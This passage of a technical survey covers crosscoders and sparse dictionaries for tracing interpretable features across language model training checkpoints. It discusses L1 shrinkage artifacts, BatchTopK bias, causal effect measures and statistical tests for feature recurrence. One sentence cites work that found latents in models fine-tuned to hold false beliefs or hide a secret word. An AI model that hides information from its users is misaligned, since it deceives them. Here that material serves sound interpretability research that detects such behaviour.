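Ge and colleagues found cases of splitting. In their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, three latents all fired on long passages containing repeated text. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for one continuous stretch of training, and vanished abruptly, and the three stretches did not overlap. They then searched crosscoders of different sizes for latents whose decoder direction at any checkpoint had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of one of the three. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was active at each checkpoint, but the total number grew with the size of the dictionary.

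In the largest crosscoder, latents that respond to repeated text replace one another during training. The smaller crosscoders show fewer replacements in the same model, so the replacements may not mean that the model repeatedly discarded its response and learned a new one. Ge and colleagues suggest that the firing pattern changed slightly during training, enough for a large dictionary to use separate latents for the different versions. They call such cases rare and say they mostly involve latents that fire often. When a latent appears or vanishes suddenly, it is therefore useful to search for a similar direction at neighbouring checkpoints, though this brings back some of the matching that the crosscoder was meant to replace.

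Because all checkpoints share one code, each crosscoder latent has a single firing pattern for the whole of training. A crosscoder therefore cannot test whether firing patterns settle before decoder directions do, as Stecher and colleagues reported. For the same reason, the texts on which a latent fires most strongly reflect the shared code rather than any one checkpoint.

### Comparison with separate dictionaries

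*Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) compares the approaches directly, but it decomposes the model's output matrix instead of its activations. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its final internal state with that token's row. A latent here represents a direction that the rows of a group of tokens share. Fitting the dictionary requires the checkpoints' weights but no text, and each row belongs to the same token throughout training.

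The comparison uses Pythia-160M and dictionaries of 8,192 latents:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Active latents per row | Share active | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints | 0.776 | 204 | 2.5% | 403 million |
| 32 separate dictionaries | 0.729–0.824 | 925–1,150 | 11–14% | 12.6 million each |
| Final checkpoint only | 0.793 | 1,088 | 13.3% | 12.6 million |

The figure of 0.793 is for the final checkpoint, and that dictionary failed on the early ones. The crosscoder's explained variance was within 0.1 of the separate dictionaries' at every checkpoint, though it used about a fifth as many latents at a time. The crosscoder has 403 million weights, which is 32 times as many as one separate dictionary and the same number as all 32 together. At equal width, giving latents a common numbering across checkpoints therefore needs no more weights than training a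 dictionary for every checkpoint.

The difference in density is harder to interpret. The crosscoder trained for 300 passes through the vocabulary and the separate dictionaries for 100, and the separate ones were not tuned to use as few latents as the crosscoder. The crosscoder's encoder also receives 32 versions of each row instead of one, which gives it more information for choosing a sparse code. A fair test would fix the number of active latents and compare the errors.

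Explained variance also fails to reveal a serious fault in this crosscoder. When *Learning to Read Out* replaced the final output matrix with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 3.76 nats per token, because the scores kept their general pattern but had the wrong scale. The main analyses use a wider crosscoder, with 24,576 latents and an explained variance of 0.92.

Repeated fits show which conclusions depend on the dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* combines six measures of change, such as how much the norms change and how far the directions turn, to find the period when the output matrix reorganises most. For 20 of 21 crosscoders for three Pythia models, this was steps 512 to 1,621, and for the other it was the next candidate period. Movement of the raw matrix, measured without a dictionary, peaked just before step 512. These results strongly support dating the general reorganisation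 to early training, close to the date that Ge and colleagues found in activations.

The share of latents that seem to fade is much less reliable because it depends on the sparsity penalty. For Pythia-160M at a width of 8,192, about 46% of latents counted as early-decaying and under 1% as persistent with the weakest penalty, compared with 7% and 83% with the strongest. Fits with different random seeds agreed to within about one percentage point, so a researcher who varied only the seed could mistake the result for a property of the model.

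### Choosing and storing the checkpoints

The choice of checkpoints can have an equally large effect. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B's output matrix, 24% of latents were early-decaying. *Learning to Read Out* fitted another crosscoder to 32 checkpoints of the same model, starting at step 256, and the share dropped to 0.02%. Cutting the original crosscoder's curves to the same range of steps still left 25% early-decaying, so measuring over a shorter range doesn't explain the drop. The new crosscoder learned different latents because it no longer had to fit the checkpoints nearest initialisation.

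The spacing of the checkpoints seems to matter less than the range of training they cover. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis of Pythia-160M with every other checkpoint, 16 in all, and got nearly the same curves at a coarser resolution. They did not try leaving out the earliest checkpoints, so some of the slow decay in their initialisation latents might depend on including those checkpoints.

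Training on a few widely spaced checkpoints takes less compute, but they are harder to describe with one shared set of latents. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by less than 0.2 in most cases. When the checkpoints were further apart in training, more latents were dead and the reconstructions were slightly worse.

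The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. With $T$ checkpoints, $n$ latents and $d$ dimensions, a crosscoder has about $2Tnd$ weights. For the largest one that Ge and colleagues fitted to Pythia-160M, this gives

$$2 \times 32 \times 98{,}304 \times 768 \approx 4.8\text{ billion}$$

That is about 30 times the size of the language model. With all 154 checkpoints, the crosscoder would have 23 billion weights. Their crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B has 8.6 billion weights, also more than the model it describes. At four bytes per number, the weights, their gradients and the Adam optimiser's two running averages per weight would take 137 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU. *Learning to Read Out* spread crosscoders of this size over four GPUs, and each took four to eight hours to train. Activation crosscoders also need the text run through every checkpoint. Ge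 and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, so their 800 million tokens had to be run 32 times.

The shared code also makes training less efficient. Lindsey and colleagues compared 18 separate dictionaries, one for each layer of a model, with a single crosscoder for all 18 layers. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. But it made better use of each latent, because it did not have to learn the same feature again for every layer.

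Finally, the researcher needs all the checkpoints before starting. A warm-started series can grow as the model trains, but a crosscoder's code depends on every checkpoint, so adding one at the end requires refitting the whole dictionary. Checkpoints that fall between the fitted ones can be covered by interpolation instead. *Learning to Read Out* tested this on eight Pythia-160M checkpoints that its crosscoder was not trained on, interpolating each one's encoder and decoder from those of the neighbouring checkpoints. Explained variance came within 0.011 of the level at the fitted checkpoints. All eight were from step 10,000 or later, so the test leaves out the period when the model changes fastest.

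To add a checkpoint from after the end of the series, a researcher could keep the existing sparse code and fit only a new decoder. This would show whether the old latents grew or faded. Like a frozen dictionary, the extended crosscoder would have no latent for a feature that the model had just learned.

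## When crosscoders wrongly mark features as new or lost

A crosscoder can give a latent a decoder norm of zero at a checkpoint even though the model has the feature there. The feature then seems to emerge later or vanish earlier than it really does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this fault to the L1 penalty. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and examined chat-only latents, whose decoder norm in the base model is at most a fifth of their norm in the chat model. Most of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder described something the base model already had, although earlier researchers had suggested that such latents describe concepts learned in chat training.

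### How the penalty erases a weak feature

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $s$ to the activations at one checkpoint, and the crosscoder rebuilds it at length $c$. If the other latents fit perfectly, the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is

$$(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$$

As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the best fit is $c = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is no larger than $\lambda/2$. But a crosscoder's penalty takes the same amount off at every checkpoint, so a latent can keep most of its norm where the feature is strong and lose all of it where the feature is weak. With $\lambda = 2$, a growing feature would look like this:

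| Step | True strength | Fitted strength | True, share of final | Fitted, share of final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 17% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

At step 2,000, leaving the feature out gives a squared error of 1. Rebuilding it at half strength would reduce the error to 0.25 but add a penalty of 1, for a worse total of 1.25. So the feature seems to appear between steps 2,000 and 4,000, although it already had a third of its final strength at step 2,000. A fading feature would likewise seem to vanish too early. Minder and colleagues call this effect complete shrinkage.

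Unless the researcher rescales the activations, more features fall below $\lambda/2$ at checkpoints where the activations are short.

### One feature divided between two latents

The L1 penalty also allows a second error, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. In the earlier example of "firm", the crosscoder used one latent for the 40 companies at both checkpoints and another for the other 60 places at the early checkpoint only. The sum in the penalty was 140.

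The crosscoder can also use one latent for all 100 places at the early checkpoint and a separate one for the 40 companies at the late checkpoint. The sum is $100 + 40 = 140$, and the reconstruction is again exact. The L1 loss is the same for both versions, but the second makes it look as if one feature vanished and another appeared, even though the model responded to company names throughout.

For a feature that never changes, the penalty is also the same whether one latent covers all 32 checkpoints or several latents each cover one stretch of training. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages using several. Under such a penalty, latents could replace one another over training, like the three for repeated text that Ge and colleagues found, without any change in firing.

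BatchTopK training limits how many latents are active, so it breaks the tie in favor of the first version of "firm", which needs 100 activations while the second needs 140. It also doesn't directly penalize decoder norms, so it doesn't subtract a fixed amount from weak features.

To find features that their L1 crosscoder had split in two, Minder and colleagues compared the chat directions of chat-only latents with the base directions of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text, so many pairs may reflect a direction that the two models use in different contexts rather than a needless split. A similar search of the BatchTopK crosscoder found no such pairs.

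### Rescaling a latent to test it

To check whether a chat-only latent is really specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and find the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum \lVert \beta\, z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models.

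Minder and colleagues separate the two faults by repeating the calculation on two parts of the activations, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. The missing vector should be in the base model's error if the penalty erased the latent's base direction, and in its reconstruction if other latents took over. They accept a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

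The latent in the table above has a fitted strength of 2 at step 8,000. Scaling it by $\beta = 1.5$ gives the true strength of 3 at that step, and scaling it by $\beta = 0.5$ gives the true strength of 1 at step 2,000. The ratio of the two scales is 0.33, which matches the feature's true relative strength and is high enough to show that the zero came from shrinkage. In the divided version of "firm", the late latent for companies would have a reconstruction ratio of 1, because the early latent reconstructs the same direction in the same 40 places.

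### How many latents failed the test

Both Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time, and described the model's middle layer. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Minder and colleagues then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. They count a latent as falsely marked if its ratio is above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: marked as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: marked as new | BatchTopK: false |
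|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoders were least reliable for the last two pairs, where the further training was narrowest. These pairs had few real differences, so nearly all the features the crosscoders marked as new were false positives.

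BatchTopK produced few false positives but missed many real differences. Minder and colleagues ranked the latents of each Gemma crosscoder by relative norm and tested the top 3,176. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents were labeled chat-only, so at least 167 of the 301 did not have that label. For the medical model, BatchTopK marked no latents as new, although 13 passed the same test.

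To test the labels against the models' behaviour, Minder and colleagues also added selected chat latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the real chat model's. Among the top BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest relative norms did no better than the other half.

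Ranked by the rescaling test instead, the best half of the L1 latents did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents. The full L1 and BatchTopK dictionaries also closed the same share of the gap, 78%. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned the difference between the models, but its decoder norms did not show which latents represented it.

### Later work on missed features

BatchTopK ranks latents by their total contribution to all the models, which favours shared ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each of two models ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they selected latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but also more divided ones, and no more that were truly chat-specific.

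Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measured the bias on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned these exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, found more of the exclusive concepts but generally produced more false positives, including some shared concepts that it had placed in the wrong part. The design would also be awkward to apply to a training history, because 32 checkpoints contain 528 possible unbroken stretches of training and each would need its own part of the dictionary.

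Small changes remain difficult even for crosscoders trained with BatchTopK. When fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, the shared latents take up nearly all the active slots, according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and lets only non-shared latents reduce that term. On ten models fine-tuned to have particular behaviours, such as holding a false belief or hiding a secret word, this method found latents that could strengthen or suppress the behaviour.

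With many checkpoints, the bias would disadvantage short-lived features. Suppose one latent contributes a vector of length 0.1 at all 32 checkpoints and another contributes one of length 1 at three checkpoints. The lengths sum to 3.2 and 3.0, so BatchTopK would rank the first latent higher, although leaving out the second adds about nine times as much squared error. A BatchTopK crosscoder can therefore omit real short-lived features, while an L1 crosscoder can show ones that never existed.

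### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Minder and colleagues tested only pairs in which one model is a further-trained version of the other. The arithmetic of shrinkage and division applies to any crosscoder with the same penalty, including one for pretraining checkpoints, but the error rates probably differ because a model changes far more during pretraining. More of the latents marked as new should therefore be genuine, and the false share may be well below the 50 to 98% in the table.

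Shrinkage may not always be the main influence on these counts. In *Learning to Read Out*, a stronger sparsity penalty reduced the share of early-decaying latents. Shrinkage alone would have increased it, because a stronger penalty erases more weak norms.

Researchers need to change the rescaling test before using it on pretraining checkpoints, because it checks for the same direction in both models. That is reasonable for Gemma, where 90% of the L1 crosscoder's shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions. Directions rotate much further during pretraining. If a feature keeps its strength but rotates by 60 degrees, the ratio falls to 0.5, and at 90 degrees it is zero.

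A researcher could instead keep the crosscoder's feature activations fixed and fit a new direction for each feature at each checkpoint by least squares, without a penalty. This would recover shrunken features even if their directions had changed. It would also pick up anything else that occurs on the same text, so a small norm would still be weak evidence that the feature was present.

Neither version of the test can distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different text. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of crosscoders.

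### Measuring a latent's effect on a task

*Crosscoding Through Time*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, adds a different kind of evidence by measuring whether a latent affects the model's answers. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints at which accuracy on subject–verb agreement or the model's activations changed markedly. They trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time:

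| Model | Training tokens at the three checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3,048 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used 400 million tokens of activations from a middle layer. All had an L1 penalty, so they are susceptible to both faults that Minder and colleagues describe.

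The usual way to assign a latent to one of two checkpoints is its relative decoder norm:

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{(2)}\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^{(1)}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{(2)}\rVert_2}$$

A value near 0 assigns the latent to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 assigns it to the second, and a value near 0.5 means that they share it. This number does not depend on any task. To find the latents that matter for grammar, Bayazit and colleagues use sentence openings such as "The octopi", where "have" is a correct continuation and "has" is wrong. They score the model by

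$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

The indirect effect of a latent is the change in $m$ when the researcher sets the latent to zero. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.3, and without the latent these become 0.5 and 0.4. Then $m$ rises from −0.69 to −0.22, and the indirect effect is 0.47. A positive value means the latent was helping the model choose correctly. Bayazit and colleagues use the gradients of $m$ to estimate the effect for all latents together, without a separate run for each one.

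The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{(t)} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{(t)}|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}_i^{(s)}|}$$

In the crosscoder for Pythia-1B, latent 6746 fires on nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance". Its shares are 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.18 at 4 billion and 0.82 at 286 billion, so Bayazit and colleagues list it as specific to the last checkpoint. But its effect at 4 billion tokens was already between a fifth and a quarter of its effect at the last checkpoint, so the label implies that the latent began to matter later than it did.

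Similarly, the Pythia list assigns seven latents to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, but three of them have 20 to 30% of their effect at 286 billion tokens.

### What the ablation tests establish

Bayazit and colleagues checked RelIE by removing important latents one at a time. For pairs of checkpoints from Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, they took the ten latents with the largest indirect effects on each of four agreement tasks. They measured how much each removal changed $m$ at the two checkpoints, and correlated the ratio of those changes with RelIE and with the relative decoder norm:

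| Model | Correlation with relative decoder norm | Correlation with RelIE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.787 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.843 | 0.952 |

The gap was largest between Pythia's checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, where the averages were 0.710 and 0.957. For OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens, the decoder norm did slightly better, with 0.941 against 0.915.

RelIE should do well on this test because it estimates the quantity that the removals measure directly. The result shows that the gradient estimate is accurate, but not that the latents describe real features or that the crosscoder assigned them to the right checkpoints. The correlations for the decoder norm are more surprising, since the norm doesn't depend on the task. Among latents that already matter to agreement, those with larger norms usually have larger effects.

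### A feature can be present without being used

Removing latent $i$ takes the vector $z_i d_i^{(t)}$ out of the activation at checkpoint $t$. If $g^{(t)}$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to that activation, the effect for a small change is roughly

$$\mathrm{IE}_i^{(t)} \approx -z_i\; d_i^{(t)} \cdot g^{(t)}$$

The effect can be zero because the latent does not fire on the test sentences, because its decoder norm is zero, or because its direction is perpendicular to the gradient. In the last case, the feature is present, but the later layers do not use it for this choice. For example, a model could form a feature for plural nouns at step 1,000 and start using it for verb agreement at step 2,000. The feature would then appear at step 1,000 according to its decoder norm and at step 2,000 according to RelIE, and both dates could be correct.

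In the Pythia crosscoder, latent 3852, which fires on "man", probably lost influence at 4 billion tokens without the feature disappearing. Its shares are 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. The model is unlikely to have stopped representing such a common word and later learned it again. More plausibly, it kept the feature but relied more on other features at 4 billion tokens. Comparing the latent's decoder norms at the three checkpoints would help to decide between these explanations.

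The formula also shows that RelIE does not correct the faults of the L1 penalty. If the penalty shrinks $d_i^{(t)}$ to zero, removing the latent changes nothing at that checkpoint, so RelIE is zero there too. If the crosscoder splits one feature into two latents, each will seem to matter only at its own checkpoint.

The Pythia list may contain such a split. Latent 8318 fires on regular plural nouns and has 99% of its effect at 4 billion tokens. Latent 15323 fires on plural nouns in technical writing and has all of its effect at 286 billion. The model may have replaced a general feature with a narrower one, or the crosscoder may have split a single feature into two latents. A high cosine similarity between the first latent's direction at 4 billion tokens and the second's at 286 billion would suggest a split.

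This uncertainty affects one of the main conclusions of *Crosscoding Through Time*, that influential new features keep forming after accuracy has levelled off. It has less effect on the broader trend from latents for particular word endings, such as "-ans", to latents for grammatical classes, because splitting one feature would not by itself make the later latent more abstract.

RelIE also does not distinguish effects that help from effects that harm. A latent with an effect of 0.4 at one checkpoint and −0.4 at the next would have a share of 0.5 at each and count as shared, even though its effect had reversed.

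### Whether another seed finds the same latents

Bayazit and colleagues trained every crosscoder with three seeds but report only average measures of fit. For the Pythia triplet, about 215 latents were active per token and 19 never fired. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the last. These figures measure how well the crosscoders reconstruct activations, but they can't be used to tell whether latent 6746 has a counterpart under another seed.

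Two of their crosscoders for pairs of checkpoints include Pythia at 4 billion tokens, which allows an indirect check. In the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a latent for plural nouns in HTML and code has all its effect at 4 billion, so it seems to have formed by then. In the crosscoder for 4 and 286 billion, a latent with almost the same description has 98% of its effect at 286 billion, so it seems to have formed later. Latents for the last part of first names show the same contradiction.

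The feature may have become about 50 times as influential after 4 billion tokens, or the short descriptions may omit differences in what the latents fire on. The second crosscoder may instead represent the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens with other latents. In any case, the date a researcher assigns to a feature can depend on which other checkpoint they include.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested directly whether particular latents recur. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder of 131,072 latents, with some reserved for each model, and then retrained it with two more seeds. They had discovered the features in the first run, so only the two retrainings test recurrence. Both retrainings again found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but only one again found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. The narrower latents for pro-China positions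 also recurred less reliably.

This sample is small and favourable. Jiralerspong and Bricken picked these latents because they were interpretable and changed the model's behaviour, and such latents may recur more often than the rest. The two models also have different architectures and were trained separately, so the result is not a recurrence rate for checkpoints of one model.

The amount of training is another reason to expect disagreement. For ordinary TopK dictionaries, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15% of classified latents were stable across seeds after 50 million training tokens, and 76% were after a billion. Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million tokens, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. Crosscoders may need a different amount of training, but either amount may have been too small for the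 latents to become stable.

A comparison between seeds would also have to check when each feature is present during training. Two crosscoders could both contain a latent for plural nouns, but one could show it from 1 billion tokens onwards and the other only at 286 billion. The second crosscoder would then reproduce the feature but not the time it first appeared.

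## Testing whether a feature appeared or vanished

Every method of following latents sometimes shows a feature appearing or vanishing when the model has neither gained nor lost one. The methods fail for different reasons, so a researcher can check one method's result against another's.

| Method | What makes it the same latent | Birth or death | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
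| Separate dictionaries, matched by direction | Similar decoder directions | No partner above a cosine threshold | Refitting, or a feature that turned | A new feature close in direction to an old one | Full training at every checkpoint |
| Separate dictionaries, matched by firing | Similar values on the same text | No partner above a correlation threshold | Refitting, or a feature that narrowed | A new feature that fires on the same text as an old one | The same, plus running text through both checkpoints |
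| Warm start | Inherited index | No fixed rule; a latent changes its text or stops firing | An index that moved to another feature | A lost feature whose latent barely moved | Short retraining at each checkpoint |
| Frozen dictionary | Same encoder and decoder | A latent starts or stops firing | A feature that turned away from its latent | A new feature without a latent | One dictionary |
| Crosscoder with L1 penalty | One shared code | Decoder norm rises from zero or falls to it | A weak norm shrunk to zero, or one feature divided in two | A change in what a feature fires on | Memory grows with the number of checkpoints |
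| Crosscoder with BatchTopK | One shared code | The same | Rare in tests on chat models | A short-lived feature | The same |

A crosscoder for a few checkpoints is affordable. *Crosscoding Through Time* fitted three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

### When agreement between methods counts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the latents at a later checkpoint describe new features. Matching by direction marks 95% of these as new, but also marks 30% of the latents for old features. A crosscoder marks 80% of the new ones and 10% of the old ones. A latent that direction matching marks as new has only a 14% chance of describing a new feature. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, a latent that both mark has a 57% chance of being new. If direction matching also wrongly marks every old feature that the crosscoder wrongly marks, the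 chance is 29%, no better than the 30% for the crosscoder alone.

If the earlier dictionary happens to lack the latent, matching the two dictionaries by direction and matching them by firing pattern will both fail. Agreement between these two methods is evidence that the feature did not merely change direction, but it is not evidence against a refitting error. A crosscoder adds more evidence because it avoids refitting between checkpoints, although it can also miss a feature that is weak early on. A probe on the raw activations is the most useful second method because it needs no dictionary.

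### A test in five steps

Take the latent for legal terms that appeared in a dictionary at step 64,000 and had no counterpart at step 32,000. The researcher trains several more dictionaries at both checkpoints, counts how often the latent recurs, compares its direction with the span of earlier latents, fits a probe and measures the latent's effect on the model. These invented results would make a strong case for a new feature:

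| Measurement | Step 32,000 | Step 64,000 | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence by direction | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Seed instability |
| Recurrence by firing pattern | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | A feature that only turned |
| Share of the direction in the span of ten earlier latents | 6% | – | A different division of the same structure |
| Probe accuracy (68% at step 0) | 70% | 95% | A feature that the earlier dictionaries missed |
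| Rise in loss after removing the direction | 0.001 nats | 0.040 nats | A latent that the model does not use |

All 40 dictionaries need different random seeds, because shared starting weights can produce matches on their own. They also need the same amount of training, because unequal training could make many features seem to appear or vanish. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared BatchTopK dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Under the strict matching rule, 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million.

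Even those match rates may be inflated, because the paper's ReLU dictionaries may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs from these dictionaries, both latents have the same index, which would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence.

The dictionaries need to be trained for long enough, as well as equally. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. Liu confirmed a similar delay in Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. If training stopped this early, most latents would recur in almost none of the 20 dictionaries at either checkpoint, so the test could not detect a change.

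### Counting recurrences

In each of the 40 dictionaries, the researcher finds the legal latent's nearest neighbour and counts a recurrence if it is a close match. The count at each of the two checkpoints estimates the probability that the latent reappears there.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the checkpoint made no difference. In that case, the 20 dictionaries containing the latent would be a random 20 of the 40. There are about 138 billion ways to choose them. In 20 × 20 = 400 of those ways, 19 come from the later checkpoint and one from the earlier, and in one way all 20 come from the later. Doubling the total to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

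$$p = \frac{2\,(400+1)}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 5.8\times 10^{-9}$$

The p-value is about 6 in a billion. The researcher may have picked this latent from 16,384 candidates, so a cautious correction is to multiply the p-value by 16,384. The result is about 0.0001, which is still strong evidence.

If the latent recurred in 12 later dictionaries and 8 earlier ones, the p-value would be about 0.34 even before correction. The recurrence rate could still have changed. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, reliably detecting the difference would take roughly 100 dictionaries per checkpoint, even for a single latent chosen in advance.

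The test also needs a minimum number of dictionaries. With $n$ at each checkpoint, the most extreme result, $n$ against zero, has a p-value of

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

Three dictionaries per checkpoint therefore can't give a p-value below 0.1. To pass the correction for 16,384 latents at the usual 0.05 level, a researcher needs at least 11 dictionaries per checkpoint. Testing a shortlist of 50 latents reduces this to seven, provided the researcher chose the shortlist using other dictionaries.

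When counting how many dictionaries at each checkpoint contain a latent, the researcher must leave out the dictionary in which they first noticed it, since that dictionary is certain to contain it. Otherwise, with three dictionaries per checkpoint, a latent that exists in only one dictionary would score 1 of 3 at that dictionary's checkpoint and 0 of 3 at the other. If the researcher chose the latent because a particular earlier dictionary lacked it, they must leave out that dictionary too.

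If a latent matched by direction recurs in far more dictionaries at one checkpoint than at another, seed instability is unlikely to be the reason, but the feature may only have changed direction between checkpoints. The researcher therefore counts again, this time matching latents by firing pattern. If the latent then recurs in 18 earlier dictionaries instead of one, the model probably already had the feature in another direction.

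### Checking the span

The earlier dictionaries might represent legal terms through several latents, none of them close to the later one. To check this, the researcher measures how much of the later latent's direction a few earlier latents can reproduce. The test uses only a few because the full set of 16,384 normally spans all 768 dimensions and so can reproduce any direction.

Instead, the researcher picks the ten latents in one earlier dictionary that fire most consistently on the same legal text. If $d$ is the later latent's direction, with length one, and $P$ projects a vector onto the span of those ten, the share of $d$ within the span is

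$$s = \lVert P d\rVert^2$$

For a random direction, the average share is 10/768, or 1.3%. Choosing the ten latents with the highest cosines would raise the chance level above 10%, so it is better to choose them by their firing. The researcher then repeats the calculation for the other earlier dictionaries.

A share of 90% would suggest that the earlier dictionaries divided the same structure differently (basis ambiguity). However, a new feature's direction can also be a combination of old ones, so the claim that the feature is new would then depend on the remaining steps.

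A low share is ambiguous if the whole group of directions has rotated. The researcher can allow for this by predicting the later latent's values from the values of the ten earlier latents on the same text. If the prediction also fails, a simple redivision is unlikely.

### Probing the raw activations

All 20 dictionaries at the earlier checkpoint might miss a feature that the model has. A linear probe can test this by predicting directly from each checkpoint's activations whether a word is a legal term. The labels should come from people or a separate classifier, not from the latent's own firing.

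A probe can succeed without any learned feature, because even an untrained network passes on information about the input token. *Learning to Read Out* uses several controls for this in its study of grammar and simple reasoning tasks:

- A probe on the untrained model measures what is decodable before learning.
- A probe on the prompt's tokens alone shows whether the words are enough.
- Probes on random numbers and on shuffled labels reveal whether the classifier is fitting noise.

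In most of its tests, the paper also puts all prompts that share a noun or pair of names on the same side of the train/test split. A probe for legal terms should likewise be tested on words that were not in its training data.

In the invented results, the probe reaches 68% before training, 70% at step 32,000 and 95% at step 64,000. The model at step 32,000 therefore had little of this information in linear form. If the probe had reached 94% at that step, the information would already have been there, and the later latent would be weak evidence of anything new. Even then, the earlier model might not have had a dedicated feature for legal terms, because a probe can combine many weak signals.

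### Measuring the effect on the model

A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations at each checkpoint and measures how much worse the model predicts legal text. It is better to use the direction from a probe trained on the same checkpoint, because a feature's direction can change during training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher and colleagues replaced the decoder directions of persistent latents in the final Pythia-160M with the same latents' directions from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed those latents. Removing a late direction from an early checkpoint's activations could similarly show no effect even if the feature were there.

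The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Stecher and colleagues' factor of 91 comes from comparing persistent latents, whose removal raised the loss by 0.90 nats in that test, with narrow latents, whose removal made almost no difference. Removing less persistent latents with equally broad roles raised the loss by 0.57 nats, and the confidence interval for this effect overlaps with the one for persistent latents. Random directions are another necessary control, because the partly random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also did well on causal editing tests.

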